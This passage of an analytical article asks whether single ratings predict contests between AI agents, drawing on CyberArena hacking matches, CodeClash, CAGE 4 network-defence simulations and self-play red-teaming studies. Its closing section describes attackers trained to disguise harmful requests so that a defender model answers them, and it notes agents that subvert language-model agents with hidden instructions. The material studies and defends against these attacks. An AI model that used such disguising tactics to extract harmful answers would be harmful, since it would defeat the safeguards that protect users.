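Xing measured how much of this voting data a single rating can't explain. The cyclic remainder made up 4.2% of the data, more than the 2.5% that chance alone would produce, and ratings account for nearly everything else. The remainder could still decide comparisons between models with almost equal ratings. It doesn't prove that any three models beat each other in a cycle, because a remainder can appear even when the order is clear. Xing attributes it to voters noticing some differences more easily than others.

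A fitted ranking can also look convincing when the data hardly support one. Luo and Liu (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* that anyone can fit a ranking to comparisons that link all the players, even if the winners were random. Their test calculates how much of the data the ratings explain, then reverses results at random and checks how often the ratings explain at least as much.

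In one example, five players have 16 results between them. The ratings explain 86% of the data, and they would explain as much for only 28 of the 65,536 possible patterns of winners. In the other example, the same pairs play but different players win. The ratings still produce an order, but they explain only 6% of the data, and they would explain at least that much for 90% of the possible patterns.

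When Luo and Liu applied the test to Chatbot Arena, it agreed with the usual method for the LLaMA family of models but gave contrasting evidence for the Pythia family. They warn that failing the test doesn't rule out a ranking, since there may be too little data.

Developers often save money by having a language model judge the answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such judges can rate a first answer above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. These inconsistencies also affected the rankings of whole models. When every model was compared with one fixed baseline, a common shortcut, the ranking depended on which baseline the researchers chose. The ranking above depended on the choice of opponent in the same way, with C first and B last when A was everyone's only opponent.

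One cause was position bias, in which a judge favours an answer because of where it appears. For stronger judges, systematically switching the positions reduced the cycles more than assigning them at random. In the same study, comparing every model with every other also brought the results closer to human preferences. An earlier attempt to fix the problem with six different prompts had achieved little, according to *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes removing inconsistent preferences from the data used to train judges.

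These cycles come partly from mistakes by the judge. They matter for forecasting a leaderboard, but they are weak evidence about contests such as Go or hacking, where the rules decide who wins.

### Contests with a clear winner

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) matched eight language models against each other in contests with objective results. The models wrote programs that competed in six games, including poker, Core War and a tank battle called RoboCode, and could revise their code after every round. Each pair of models played ten 15-round tournaments in each game, for 1,680 tournaments in total.

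Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished first overall with an Elo rating of 1389, ahead of GPT-5 with 1360. These ratings imply a 54% chance that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would win a tournament between them. The ratings for each game give very different forecasts.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Forecast chance that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1389 | 1360 | 54% |
| Core War | 1641 | 1199 | 93% |
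| Poker | 1248 | 1599 | 12% |

The two models may be good at different games, which would explain this without a cycle. But someone who knows which game they will play can forecast the winner far better than someone who knows only their overall ratings.

Yang and colleagues ran two checks on the stability of their ranking, both of which resampled the results and fitted the ratings again. About 98% of pairs kept the same order. This is good evidence that luck did not decide the ranking, but it doesn't test whether one number per model is enough to forecast who wins. Even a perfectly stable ranking can give the wrong favourite for some matches, as in the example with three schedules. One of the checks also generated its artificial results from the fitted ratings, so it could not have revealed a cycle.

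A model's latest result also helps predict its next one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of rounds right after a loss. For OpenAI's o3, the figure fell from 65% to 26%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle to change a failing strategy. Part of the drop must come from the fact that losses are more likely against strong opponents or in games the model plays badly. Whatever the cause, a single lost round is a reason for a forecaster to abandon the overall rating.

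Rock-paper-scissors ought to be the hardest case for ratings. *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* entered 54 programs in tournaments of 500-round matches. Some programs followed simple rules, while others used neural networks to predict the opponent's next move. The ranking changed considerably when the set of opponents changed, and a different method came first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

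The study also found 177 cycles of three programs, a number described as substantial in its abstract. But 54 programs form 24,804 trios, so if the count covers all of them, fewer than 1% were cycles, far below the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each matchup. These programs could therefore mostly be ranked, even though they were playing rock-paper-scissors. This is probably because skill at predicting the opponent matters over 500 rounds, and the programs that scored best did so mainly by exploiting predictable opponents. Their scores would then depend on how many predictable opponents took part, so rankings can change with the opponents even when cycles are rare.

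Wolfram, in *Games between Programs*, ruled out sampling error by testing every possible program up to a certain size. The programs played repeated matching pennies, each using only two or three internal states to remember its opponent's moves. Among the 956 distinct three-state programs, one had the highest average score, another had the highest median score, and a third did best against two-state opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players can gain by cooperating, the best two-state program took the lead only after 13 rounds. Even with complete data, which program was best depended on the opponents, the length of the match and how scores were averaged.

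### A fair test of ratings

Most of these studies describe results that were already known. To test forecasting, researchers would hide some pairings, fit several methods to the rest and compare their log loss on the hidden matches. Bertrand and colleagues did this with percentage errors instead of log loss. The methods should include ordinary Elo, a separate Elo rating for each game or role, and at least one method that allows for cycles. If the methods that allow for cycles did clearly better than Elo, the cycles would be real and useful for forecasting, but if they did no better, one number per player would be enough for that contest.

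Detecting most cycles would take more matches than most tournaments provide. With 400 matches per pair, a forecaster can barely tell a 55% favourite from an even match. Each pair in CodeClash played 60 tournaments, or ten per game. With ten tournaments, the margin of error on a win rate is about 30 percentage points either way, so only the most lopsided cycles can be detected.

The researchers should also test each method on a different set of opponents from the one they fitted it to, because a method that forecasts well for one group may forecast badly for another. The hardest test would be a newcomer that has not played anyone. Elo, multidimensional Elo and the other methods based on past results would have no data on it. A forecaster would need other information, such as how much compute the newcomer used, which opponents it trained against, or its source code. Kumar and colleagues could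 partly predict from a program's source code how many opponents it would beat, but not which ones.

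## What contests between AI hacking agents show

Hacking contests look like a promising place to find cycles. Each agent has to break into its opponent's systems while protecting its own, and it may be much better at one than the other, or understand some kinds of software flaw better than others. The winner could therefore depend on whether one agent's attacks exploit the kinds of flaw the other tends to miss. Alternatively, some agents may be better hackers overall, in which case they should beat most opponents and ratings should predict their matches well.

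Each contestant is a finished agent that combines a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. As far as anyone has reported, the agents didn't train against each other, so their matches can help show whether skill or matchup decides the winner, but not whether the training method matters.

### Attack-and-defence contests

Hackers have played capture the flag at their gatherings since the mid-1990s, as Schneier explains in *AIs as Computer Hackers*. A flag is secret text stored on a computer, and obtaining it shows that a competitor got in. In the solo version, competitors attack targets that nobody is defending. In an attack-and-defence contest, each side attacks the other's services while keeping its own secure and running.

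What an agent must do to win depends on its opponent. Learning to exploit a weakness in the tenth minute is useless if the opponent repaired it in the fifth. An agent also can't protect itself by shutting everything down, because it loses points when its services stop working.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes seven racks of computers facing one another in a Las Vegas ballroom, without human operators. A system named Mayhem won, then finished last against human teams at that year's DEF CON hacking convention. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes similar competitions backed by China's government.

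A single tournament always produces a final ranking, whether or not its entrants beat each other in cycles. The 2016 final therefore can't show whether such cycles existed among its entrants. Finding out would require repeated matches between the same pairs.

Many recent tests of AI hacking have no opponent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave AI agents challenges that people had found hard even with AI help, and the agents solved each one in under an hour. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network also had no active defenders when two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat it in December 2026, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

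The security company Alias Robotics reports that adding AI defenders to its simulated networks cut attackers' success rate from 100% to between 0% and 55%. But Sperisen and colleagues note that tests with active defenders are more expensive to build.

### How CyberArena works

The most informative contest so far is CyberArena, which researchers from 2077AI, UC Berkeley and several other institutions published in October 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives its main figures in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026). Twelve combinations of model and harness played 466 valid matches.

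A match has three 20-minute rounds, and both agents attack and defend at the same time. At the start of each round, the organisers plant new flags on both sides, and the old ones expire. Repairs carry over, so an attack that worked in the first round may fail in the second.

Defenders may rewrite code and restart programs. A separate checker tests whether the service still does its job, with a test written for each challenge, so an agent that blocks all traffic loses points. The final score has three equally weighted parts:

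- the rounds in which the agent captured its opponent's flag
- the rounds in which it kept its own flag
- how well its service kept working

The researchers built 40 challenges, 14 from earlier attack-and-defence competitions and 26 from publicly known flaws in real open-source software. For each, they prepared a flawed and a repaired version and checked that the known attack worked only on the flawed one.

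Their ranking comes from a statistical model rather than a simple count of wins. The model rates each entry separately on attacking, defending and keeping services available. It also accounts for the challenge's difficulty, the round, who won the previous round, and whether an entry is especially good with certain kinds of flaw. After 48 matches to calibrate the model, they ran further matches in batches of 24, choosing the most informative pairings and refitting the model after each batch.

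### Two entries well ahead of the rest

| Entry | Expected score | Matches won | Cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 78.6 | 83% | $17.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 73.8 | 86% | $30.60 |
| GLM-5.3 with OpenCode | 68.5 | 59% or less | $4.70 |
| The other nine | 56.3 to 67.1 | 59% or less | – |

The gap between the top two and everyone else is good evidence of a real difference in skill. Entries played about 78 matches each on average, so an 85% win rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 joined only in the 18th of 22 batches and may have played fewer. Even with 40 matches, its margin of error would be about 11 points, well below its 27-point lead over the best of the ten entries outside the top two.

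Newer models also did better than older ones from the same family. With Claude Code as the harness for both, Claude Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 6.5 points more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, again with the same harness. This is what one would expect if stronger models do better against most opponents.

Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage was speed. In the first round, its median time to a first repair was 2.3 minutes, while the other entries' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, it captured a flag from Claude Opus 4.8 after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own service after 1.2. Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants of it, but held back all three repairs until 18.9 minutes. An early repair helps against any attacker who knows the flaw, so this speed is closer to general skill than to a favourable matchup.

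GPT-5.6 Sol also recovered better. After losing its flag in one round, it lost it again in the next 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others. A forecaster could use these figures to revise the odds between rounds. But hard challenges and strong opponents must explain some of the pattern, as with the repeated losses in CodeClash.

An agent can have a high overall win rate and still lose consistently to one opponent. Suppose an agent plays 11 opponents equally often, beats ten of them 95% of the time and loses every match to the eleventh. It wins 86% of its matches, the same share as Claude Opus 5. Nothing suggests that Claude Opus 5 has such an opponent, but its overall win rate isn't enough to rule one out.

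### Perfect scores that don't carry over

CyberArena also tested three of the models alone on the 40 challenges, with no defender and two attempts each. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30. By the third round of real matches on those 30 challenges, they captured the flag 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively.

All three scored 100% on these challenges in the solo test, so a forecaster couldn't have used those results to predict which would win the contest. The contest separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the other two by at least 15 points.

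The fall may have causes other than the defenders' repairs. The agents also had to protect their own services within the same 20 minutes, so some may have run out of time. The three models also faced different opponents. No model repaired flaws faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it never had to attack a service defended by a copy of itself. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a simulated network-defence test, warns in general that "a ranking made under one adversary is not evidence about another".

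The contest scores are limited too, because they are relative. The UK AI Security Institute reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the network that fell in December. It came first in CyberArena because it did better than the 11 other entries, and its score would fall if stronger ones joined.

### Being good at one role doesn't make a cycle

In CyberArena, entries that attacked well usually defended well too. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.85, out of a maximum of 1, so few entries specialized in one or the other. Specialists in attack or defense wouldn't create cycles, so having few of them doesn't make cycles less likely.

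Give each agent an attack score a and a defence score d, and suppose A's chance of capturing B's flag rises with a_A − d_B. A captures more flags than B, on average, if

a_A − d_B > a_B − d_A

Adding d_A and d_B to both sides turns this into

a_A + d_A > a_B + d_B

So the agent with the higher total is the favourite, and totals can always be ranked in a single order. A brilliant attacker who defends badly may have wild, high-scoring matches, but it can't be part of a cycle for that reason alone. (This holds only when both sides play both roles and captures decide the result.)

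Cycles can occur when agents know about different kinds of flaws. In this invented example, each agent can exploit one kind but fails to protect itself against another.

| Agent | Can exploit | Can't defend against |
|---|---|---|
| A | Type 1 | Type 3 |
| B | Type 2 | Type 1 |
| C | Type 3 | Type 2 |

Agent A can break into agent B but not the reverse, so A beats B. B beats C and C beats A in the same way. All three are equally good attackers and equally good defenders overall, so ratings would give every match even odds.

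CyberArena meets some of the conditions for a strategy cycle. Outside cryptography, an entry that was especially good at attacking one kind of flaw was not reliably better at defending against it. These differences may not be large enough to produce a cycle, since most of them would tend to cancel out in a match that covers many kinds of flaw.

The researchers checked their ranking against a Bradley–Terry ranking, which gives each entry one rating based on its wins and losses, much as Elo does. The two agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.85. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve entries make 66 pairs, so the two rankings ordered about five of them differently.

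Agreement between two overall rankings isn't evidence against cycles, because the rankings can agree perfectly even if half the agents beat each other in loops. Predicting the results of held-out matches would be a better test.

One of the five disagreements was over first place. Claude Opus 5 led the Bradley–Terry ranking, and it won three, lost two and drew three of its direct matches with GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

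### Seven matches per pair

A cycle shows up only in the results between individual pairs of agents. CyberArena's 466 matches covered 66 pairs, an average of about seven each, but the number varied by pair because the researchers chose the most informative matches.

Seven matches can't reliably identify a favourite. If two agents are exactly equal and never draw, one particular agent wins five or more of the seven 23% of the time:

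(21 + 7 + 1)/128 = 29/128 ≈ 0.23

The numerator adds up the ways to win exactly five, six and seven matches, out of 128 equally likely sequences. The chance that either agent wins at least five is about 45%, twice the chance for one particular agent.

Chance therefore often produces apparent cycles. Suppose three agents have a clear order, and the better one in each pair wins 60% of the time. After seven matches per pair, the worse agent is ahead in each pair 29% of the time, and the results form a cycle 21% of the time. Three equal agents would produce a cycle only slightly more often, 25% of the time.

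Twelve entries make 220 trios. If all 66 pairs had a 60% favourite and the true order contained no cycles, seven matches per pair would still produce about 45 apparent cycles on average. If all 12 entries were equal, there would be about 55. The real field differs from both cases because the top two entries are clearly stronger, but the other ten are within about 12 points of each other. A list of cycles among those ten would be nearly useless without more matches.

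The same small number of matches can also hide a real cycle. If agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time, seven matches per pair would show the cycle only about 36% of the time.

CyberArena gives good evidence that two entries were more skilled than the rest, but very weak evidence for or against cycles among the others. Czarnecki and colleagues would predict roughly this pattern, with a clear order at the top and many entries of similar skill in the middle, but any contest with two strong entrants and too few matches would look the same.

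### Winners when both sides are the same

An earlier experiment gives some idea of how much luck these contests involve. For *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 attack-and-defence matches on Hack The Box, a training platform. Both teams in every match used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, in the same harness, CAI. Each team had one agent attacking and another defending.

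The matches lasted 15 minutes. A team could earn 300 points by capturing two flags and another 200 by keeping its service running. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often 200–200 with no flags captured. Only three of the 11 wins came from capturing a flag. In most of the others, the team whose service had less downtime won.

Nearly half the matches produced a winner even though neither team had a better model or harness, so the wins must have come from luck or from some accidental difference between the two sides. A forecaster who treated each win as a sign of skill would have been wrong all 11 times. Newer models capture flags far more often, so CyberArena's results may be less random. Matches between identical entries would be an easy way to check.

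The study's main question was whether AI is better at attack or defence, and the answer depended on what counted as success. There were 46 teams across 23 matches.

| Outcome | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the opponent's system | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept the opponent out throughout | 7 | 15.2% |

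Defence looks nearly twice as successful as attack if any repair counts as a success. When defenders must also keep the service running, the difference is no longer statistically significant. With only 46 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this result doesn't show that attack and defence are equally hard.

Scoring rules also affect who wins. In one match, a team captured a flag worth 100 points but lost 100 points for downtime, so it drew with a team that had captured nothing. It would have won if flags had been worth slightly more. Two contests with the same agents could therefore have different favourites if their organisers weigh security and availability differently.

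*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, a related study from the same group (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), compared models on several kinds of security test. The models scored about 70% on questions about security knowledge, but their success rate in attack-and-defence contests was between 20% and 40%. The choice of harness changed results in these contests by a factor of up to 2.6. A forecaster who knows which two models are playing but not which harnesses they use therefore lacks important information.

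Both studies come from Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. The company also compares its own models with rivals such as Claude Opus 4.6, so it has a stake in who wins. The results are still worth considering, but independent researchers should repeat them before anyone relies on the rankings. Bias is less of a concern in the matches between identical teams, since neither side was a rival's product.

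### A cycle in a coding contest

*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in a neighbouring field whose results demonstrably contain a cycle, which CyberArena's overall scores can't establish for its own results. In *SWE-Duel*, coding agents set problems for each other. One agent adds a new feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. Its opponent reviews the code without being told that there is a bug, and wins the turn if it fixes the bug without breaking anything else. To keep the problems fair, a fresh copy of the agent that hid the bug must first find and fix it under the same conditions.

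Ten combinations of model and harness played each other once, and an eleventh joined later and played five matches. Each match had 30 turns, and each agent reviewed 15 of the other's problems. The table shows the four combinations that used one of two models.

| Rank | Entry | Won–drawn–lost | Turns won when hiding bugs | Turns won when reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 with Codex | 8–1–1 | 11.3% | 98.7% |
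| 2 | Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent | 8–0–2 | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 with mini-swe-agent | 5–3–1 | 10.4% | 97.0% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code | 2–2–6 | 7.3% | 87.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 finished second with one harness and eighth with another, mainly because it won far fewer turns when hiding bugs with the second one. An entry that failed to produce a valid problem automatically lost that turn, which may account for part of the difference. GPT-5.5's performance depended less on its harness.

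The top two agents had different strengths. GPT-5.5 with Codex was the best reviewer, and Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent was the best at hiding bugs. As in the hacking contest, this difference doesn't create a cycle by itself.

The published records prove that there was a cycle, even without the result of each match. All 11 entries lost at least once, so a chain that starts at any entry can always move to one that beat it, then to one that beat that, and so on. With only 11 entries, the chain must eventually return to one it has already visited, which completes a cycle of wins. The cycle may involve more than three entries, because some pairs drew.

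Luck could easily have produced the cycle. Each pair met only once, and the agent that fixed more of the other's 15 problems won. The best reviewers almost never failed, so a single missed bug could decide a match. The cycle is therefore weak evidence that rematches would have the same winners.

The contests also gave clear evidence of skill. Minn and colleagues had several versions of one model hide bugs for a fixed reviewer to find. The newest version's bugs defeated the reviewer 42.9% of the time, while older versions' bugs did so as little as 4.0% of the time.

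### How many matches a real cycle takes

The number of matches needed depends on how lopsided the pairings are. The match counts below give an 80% chance of showing which agent in a pair is the favourite, at the usual 5% significance level and ignoring draws.

| Favourite's true win rate | Matches per pair | Matches for all 66 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 20 | About 1,300 |
| 70% | About 50 | About 3,300 |
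| 60% | About 200 | About 13,000 |

CyberArena would have needed nearly three times as many matches to reliably detect even the most lopsided pairings. Confirming a three-way cycle requires three such results, and the chance of getting all three with that many matches would be only about half.

With enough matches, a contest can reveal pairings in which the lower-rated agent is the favourite. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares 50 trained card-game agents that all played each other. In 26 of the 190 pairs among the top 20, the lower-rated agent clearly won the head-to-head. If all 190 pairs had been evenly matched, luck would have produced only about five such results. The higher-rated agent was therefore the wrong favourite in at least one pairing in eight. This shows that matchups mattered, but it doesn't prove that 26 cycles exist, because a strong but inconsistent agent can have too low a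 rating without being in any cycle.

The 20 agents also played 200 games each against two language models. All 20 won easily, with win rates between 82.5% and 92.8%, so skill was enough to predict that a trained agent would beat a language model. But an agent's rank among the 20 did not help predict its rank against the language models. The correlation between the two was −0.12 or −0.28, depending on the ranking used.

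A hacking contest could collect the same kind of data. Every pair of entries would play equally often on the same challenges, with the same time limit, and the organisers would publish each match's score and the kinds of flaw involved. Some models would enter with two harnesses, to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Each entry would also play against a copy of itself, to measure how often luck alone produces a winner. Adiga (2026) has presented plans for a Cyber Autonomy Arena in which researchers could combine different attackers and defenders across many simulated networks, which would make it easier to collect results for every pair.

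Organisers with less money could use CyberArena's existing results to pick the few trios that look most like cycles, then play new matches between only those agents. New matches are essential because the most cyclic-looking of 220 trios will look convincing even if it arose by luck. At 200 matches per pair, one trio would take 600 matches. A match between CyberArena's two leaders costs about $48 in model fees, so 600 matches would cost less than $30,000 even at that price.

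## What happens when attackers and defenders are trained against each other

The agents in CyberArena were fully trained beforehand. Other researchers train attackers and defenders together, hoping that each new attack will force the defender to improve. But as with the predator and prey robots, a defender may learn to stop the latest attack and forget how to stop an earlier one, which then works again.

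Results against the latest opponent can't show this. In the invented example below, two defenders have each trained against three attackers in turn. The figures are the share of attacks that succeed after the third round.

| Attacker | Against a defender that remembers | Against a defender that forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Round 2 | 5% | 30% |
| Round 3 (latest) | 5% | 5% |

Both defenders stop 95% of the latest attacks, so only tests against older attackers can distinguish them. Cliff and Miller used the same idea when they plotted how champions performed against ancestral opponents.

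### Simulated networks

Training an attacker on a working company network would be dangerous, so researchers use simulators. CAGE is a series of public challenges built on a simulator called CybORG. In the fourth, CAGE 4, five defending agents protect a company network from a scripted attacker for 500 steps. They can inspect machines, restore them to a clean state or set up decoys. They lose points when simulated users can't work or the attacker disrupts a machine, so scores are negative, and −100 is better than −200. Cyberwheel is a simpler simulator that can handle larger networks. It represents only routers, sections of a network and individual machines (hosts), and its defenders can only add or remove decoys.

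Most studies that use these simulators train one side against a fixed opponent. They can show whether a defender trained against one attacker can stop another, but not what happens when both sides keep learning.

In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on their own simulator. They trained defenders against three attackers that followed simple search rules, and trained another attacker without exposing it to those defenders. This attacker reached its targets at an average cost of 301 points, compared with 717 for the best of the search rules. All the defenders did significantly worse against it than against the three they had trained on.

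Overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation, because a hand-written defender that had not learned from any attacker also did worse. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the trained attacker may have succeeded by favouring a route with fewer steps that defenders could see. The trained attacker was harder for every defender, but when some alerts were wrong, the defender with the best average against the search rules also had the best average against the trained attacker.

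*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, the November 2026 audit, tested the two released CAGE 4 defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The auditors modified the standard attacker by hand so that it took control of machines faster and spent more time disrupting them. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −843. Both lost about six times as many points as before, but H-MARL Expert stayed ahead.

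An unfamiliar attacker can be easier to stop than a familiar one. The auditors also tested KEEP against eight simple attackers from *Trident* (2026), a framework for testing automated defenders, and KEEP did better against seven of them than against the standard one. Attackers that learn are more dangerous. *Trident* includes one that plans with a small trained language model. It reduced defenders' performance in CAGE 4 by an average of 628% (possible because the scores are negative) and their reward in Cyberwheel by over 99%.

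Further training helped KEEP only a little. The auditors trained it further against their modified attacker in three separate runs, which gained 26, 72 and 109 points on average. KEEP had been losing more than 1,100 points, so even the best run recovered only about a tenth of the loss. Against a milder version of the attacker, one run gained 70 points and the other two lost 52 and 124. Training against a new attacker may therefore make a defender worse even against that attacker. The auditors scored each run only against the attacker it had just trained on, so these results don't show whether KEEP forgot how to stop the original one.

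Random variation in scores also makes forgetting hard to detect in CAGE 4. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and its average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries in the original challenge were only 4.65 points apart. If both vary as much as KEEP does, each would need about 2,900 episodes for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Researchers who compare old and new defenders over 100 episodes could easily mistake random variation for a change in skill.

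### When the better attacker depends on the network

*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers that learned by trial and error in the simulator with attackers that used language models with no further training. The defenders were trained programs that stayed fixed. An attack succeeded if it disrupted at least one machine. Each figure below is for the best of three versions, over 200 attempts.

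| Network | Attackers that learned in the simulator | Language-model attackers |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0.0% | 55.0% |

These gaps are much too large to be chance. Every attacker got into at least one machine in every attempt, so the differences arose later. On the largest network, the attackers trained in the simulator almost never gained full control of a machine, while the best language model did so in 91% of attempts. In CAGE 4, the same model gained full control in 96% of attempts but went on to disrupt a machine in only 18%. The choice of language model also mattered, since another model, which its developers had also trained for security work, never disrupted anything on any network.

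The reversal isn't an intransitive cycle, because both the network and the defender changed between tests. It's unclear from the experiment which change caused it. But a forecaster who had seen only the CAGE 4 results would have picked the wrong attacker on the largest network.

The best defender can also change as an attacker learns. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people and two kinds of program defended a six-node network for 40 rounds. The people did better in the first ten rounds, the programs in the next ten, and the people again in the last 20. The differences were small, and the attacker moved mostly at random early, so this is weak evidence that the ranking really changed.

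### Computing an equilibrium for network defence

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) train both attackers and defenders in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*. They use policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly add new strategies trained against a mix of the stored ones. This is a form of empirical game analysis, in which researchers estimate the payoff table from simulated matches because they can't derive it from the rules.

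A complete table of this kind would also show cycles, since it pairs every stored attacker with every stored defender. Suppose at least one side in every pairing could do better by switching to another stored strategy. If the sides take turns switching to their best responses, they can never settle on a pairing, and because the table is finite, they must eventually return to an earlier one.

Filling the table is the expensive part, so Lanier and colleagues simulate only some of the pairings and train a group of small neural networks to predict the rest. To choose the next pairing, they multiply three numbers:

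- how often the defender's estimated equilibrium mix uses that defender
- how often the attacker's estimated equilibrium mix uses that attacker
- how uncertain the predicted payoff is

They usually simulate the pairing with the highest product. They sometimes choose a pairing at random instead, because the networks' outputs don't show which predictions about unsimulated pairings are wrong.

This method leaves some payoffs inaccurate, so it needs a new way to judge the result. An older theorem shows that if the largest error anywhere in the table is τ, neither side can gain more than 2τ by deviating from the equilibrium of the estimated table. Lanier and colleagues instead weight each error by how often the opponent uses the corresponding strategy.

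Suppose the attacker's mix uses one strategy 90% of the time, a second 10% of the time and a third never. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the defender's payoffs against them are off by at most 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40. The older theorem guarantees only that the defender can gain no more than 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 by switching. The new one lowers this to

2 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.028

The large error doesn't matter because the attacker never uses that strategy. Lanier and colleagues also prove that once they have simulated every strategy against the other side's equilibrium mix, errors in the remaining predictions can't affect how much either side could gain. If each side has 50 strategies and its mix uses three of them, this takes 50 × 3 + 50 × 3 − 3 × 3 = 291 simulated pairings instead of 50 × 50 = 2,500.

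In three artificial games, the new bounds were four to six times tighter than the old one. The method also found the least exploitable equilibria at the smallest budgets on two security simulators. One simulates a network of language-model agents that an attacker can subvert with hidden instructions. On that simulator, the method needed one simulated payoff to reach a level that took four without its rule for choosing pairings.

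These savings make equilibrium analysis more practical, but they don't show whether training goes in cycles. The method puts little effort into strategies that the equilibrium no longer uses, so its estimates may be poor for the old attackers that would reveal forgetting. Its measure of exploitability also covers only the stored strategies, and a newly trained attacker might do much better, as one did against KataGo.

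### Training language models to attack and defend

Red-teaming a language model means looking for requests that make it give harmful answers. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, automated both sides of this in a method called Self-RedTeam. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender about which kind it is.
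2. The defender answers or refuses, without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate model judges whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns reward for avoiding harm, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, and both learn from the result.

The harmless requests are essential. Without them, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

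In Self-RedTeam, a single model learns both to attack and to defend. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, argue that this gives the network conflicting objectives. They train two separate models in turns, freezing one while the other learns. They first train the attacker on worked examples, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks.

Neither method trains against stored opponents from earlier rounds. If the training method determines whether strategies cycle, this should make cycling more likely. But both methods penalise a model for moving too far from a reference version, which resembles the regularisation that stops learners from cycling in small games.

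Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium would respond safely to any request. Suppose a refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some request produced an average below 0, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which every answer the defender might give is safe, not just the average. Both proofs assume that the judge is right and that training reaches an equilibrium, so they don't cover a learner that circles an equilibrium forever.

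### Were new defenders tested against old attackers?

In Self-RedTeam, the defender learned to stop more than its latest opponent's attacks. On one standard set of disguised harmful requests, attacks on a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded 74.2% of the time before training. Training against a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 50.5%, while self-play reduced it to 37.2%. The model trained on fixed attacks had quickly learned to stop nearly all of them, so its success in training overstated how well it resisted other attacks.

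Self-play also reduced the success rates of three automated attack methods from other researchers, from 76% to 66%, from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. Attackers used more varied tactics under self-play, where no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, than when training against a fixed defender, where one tactic made up 86.3%.

In Liu and colleagues' main results, the defender gradually won more often as training continued, but only against opponents that were also changing. Those results don't include tests of late defenders against early attackers from the same run.

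Wen and colleagues ran the right test by pitting attackers and defenders saved at different stages of MAGIC's training against each other on 320 harmful requests. They report that attackers improved at first, defenders then adapted quickly, and the contest gradually settled into an equilibrium. This is evidence against an endless cycle. But the attackers may have stopped finding new weaknesses because they had reached their limits, not because the defender had none left. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that how well the attacker explores depends heavily on its first examples and its model size.

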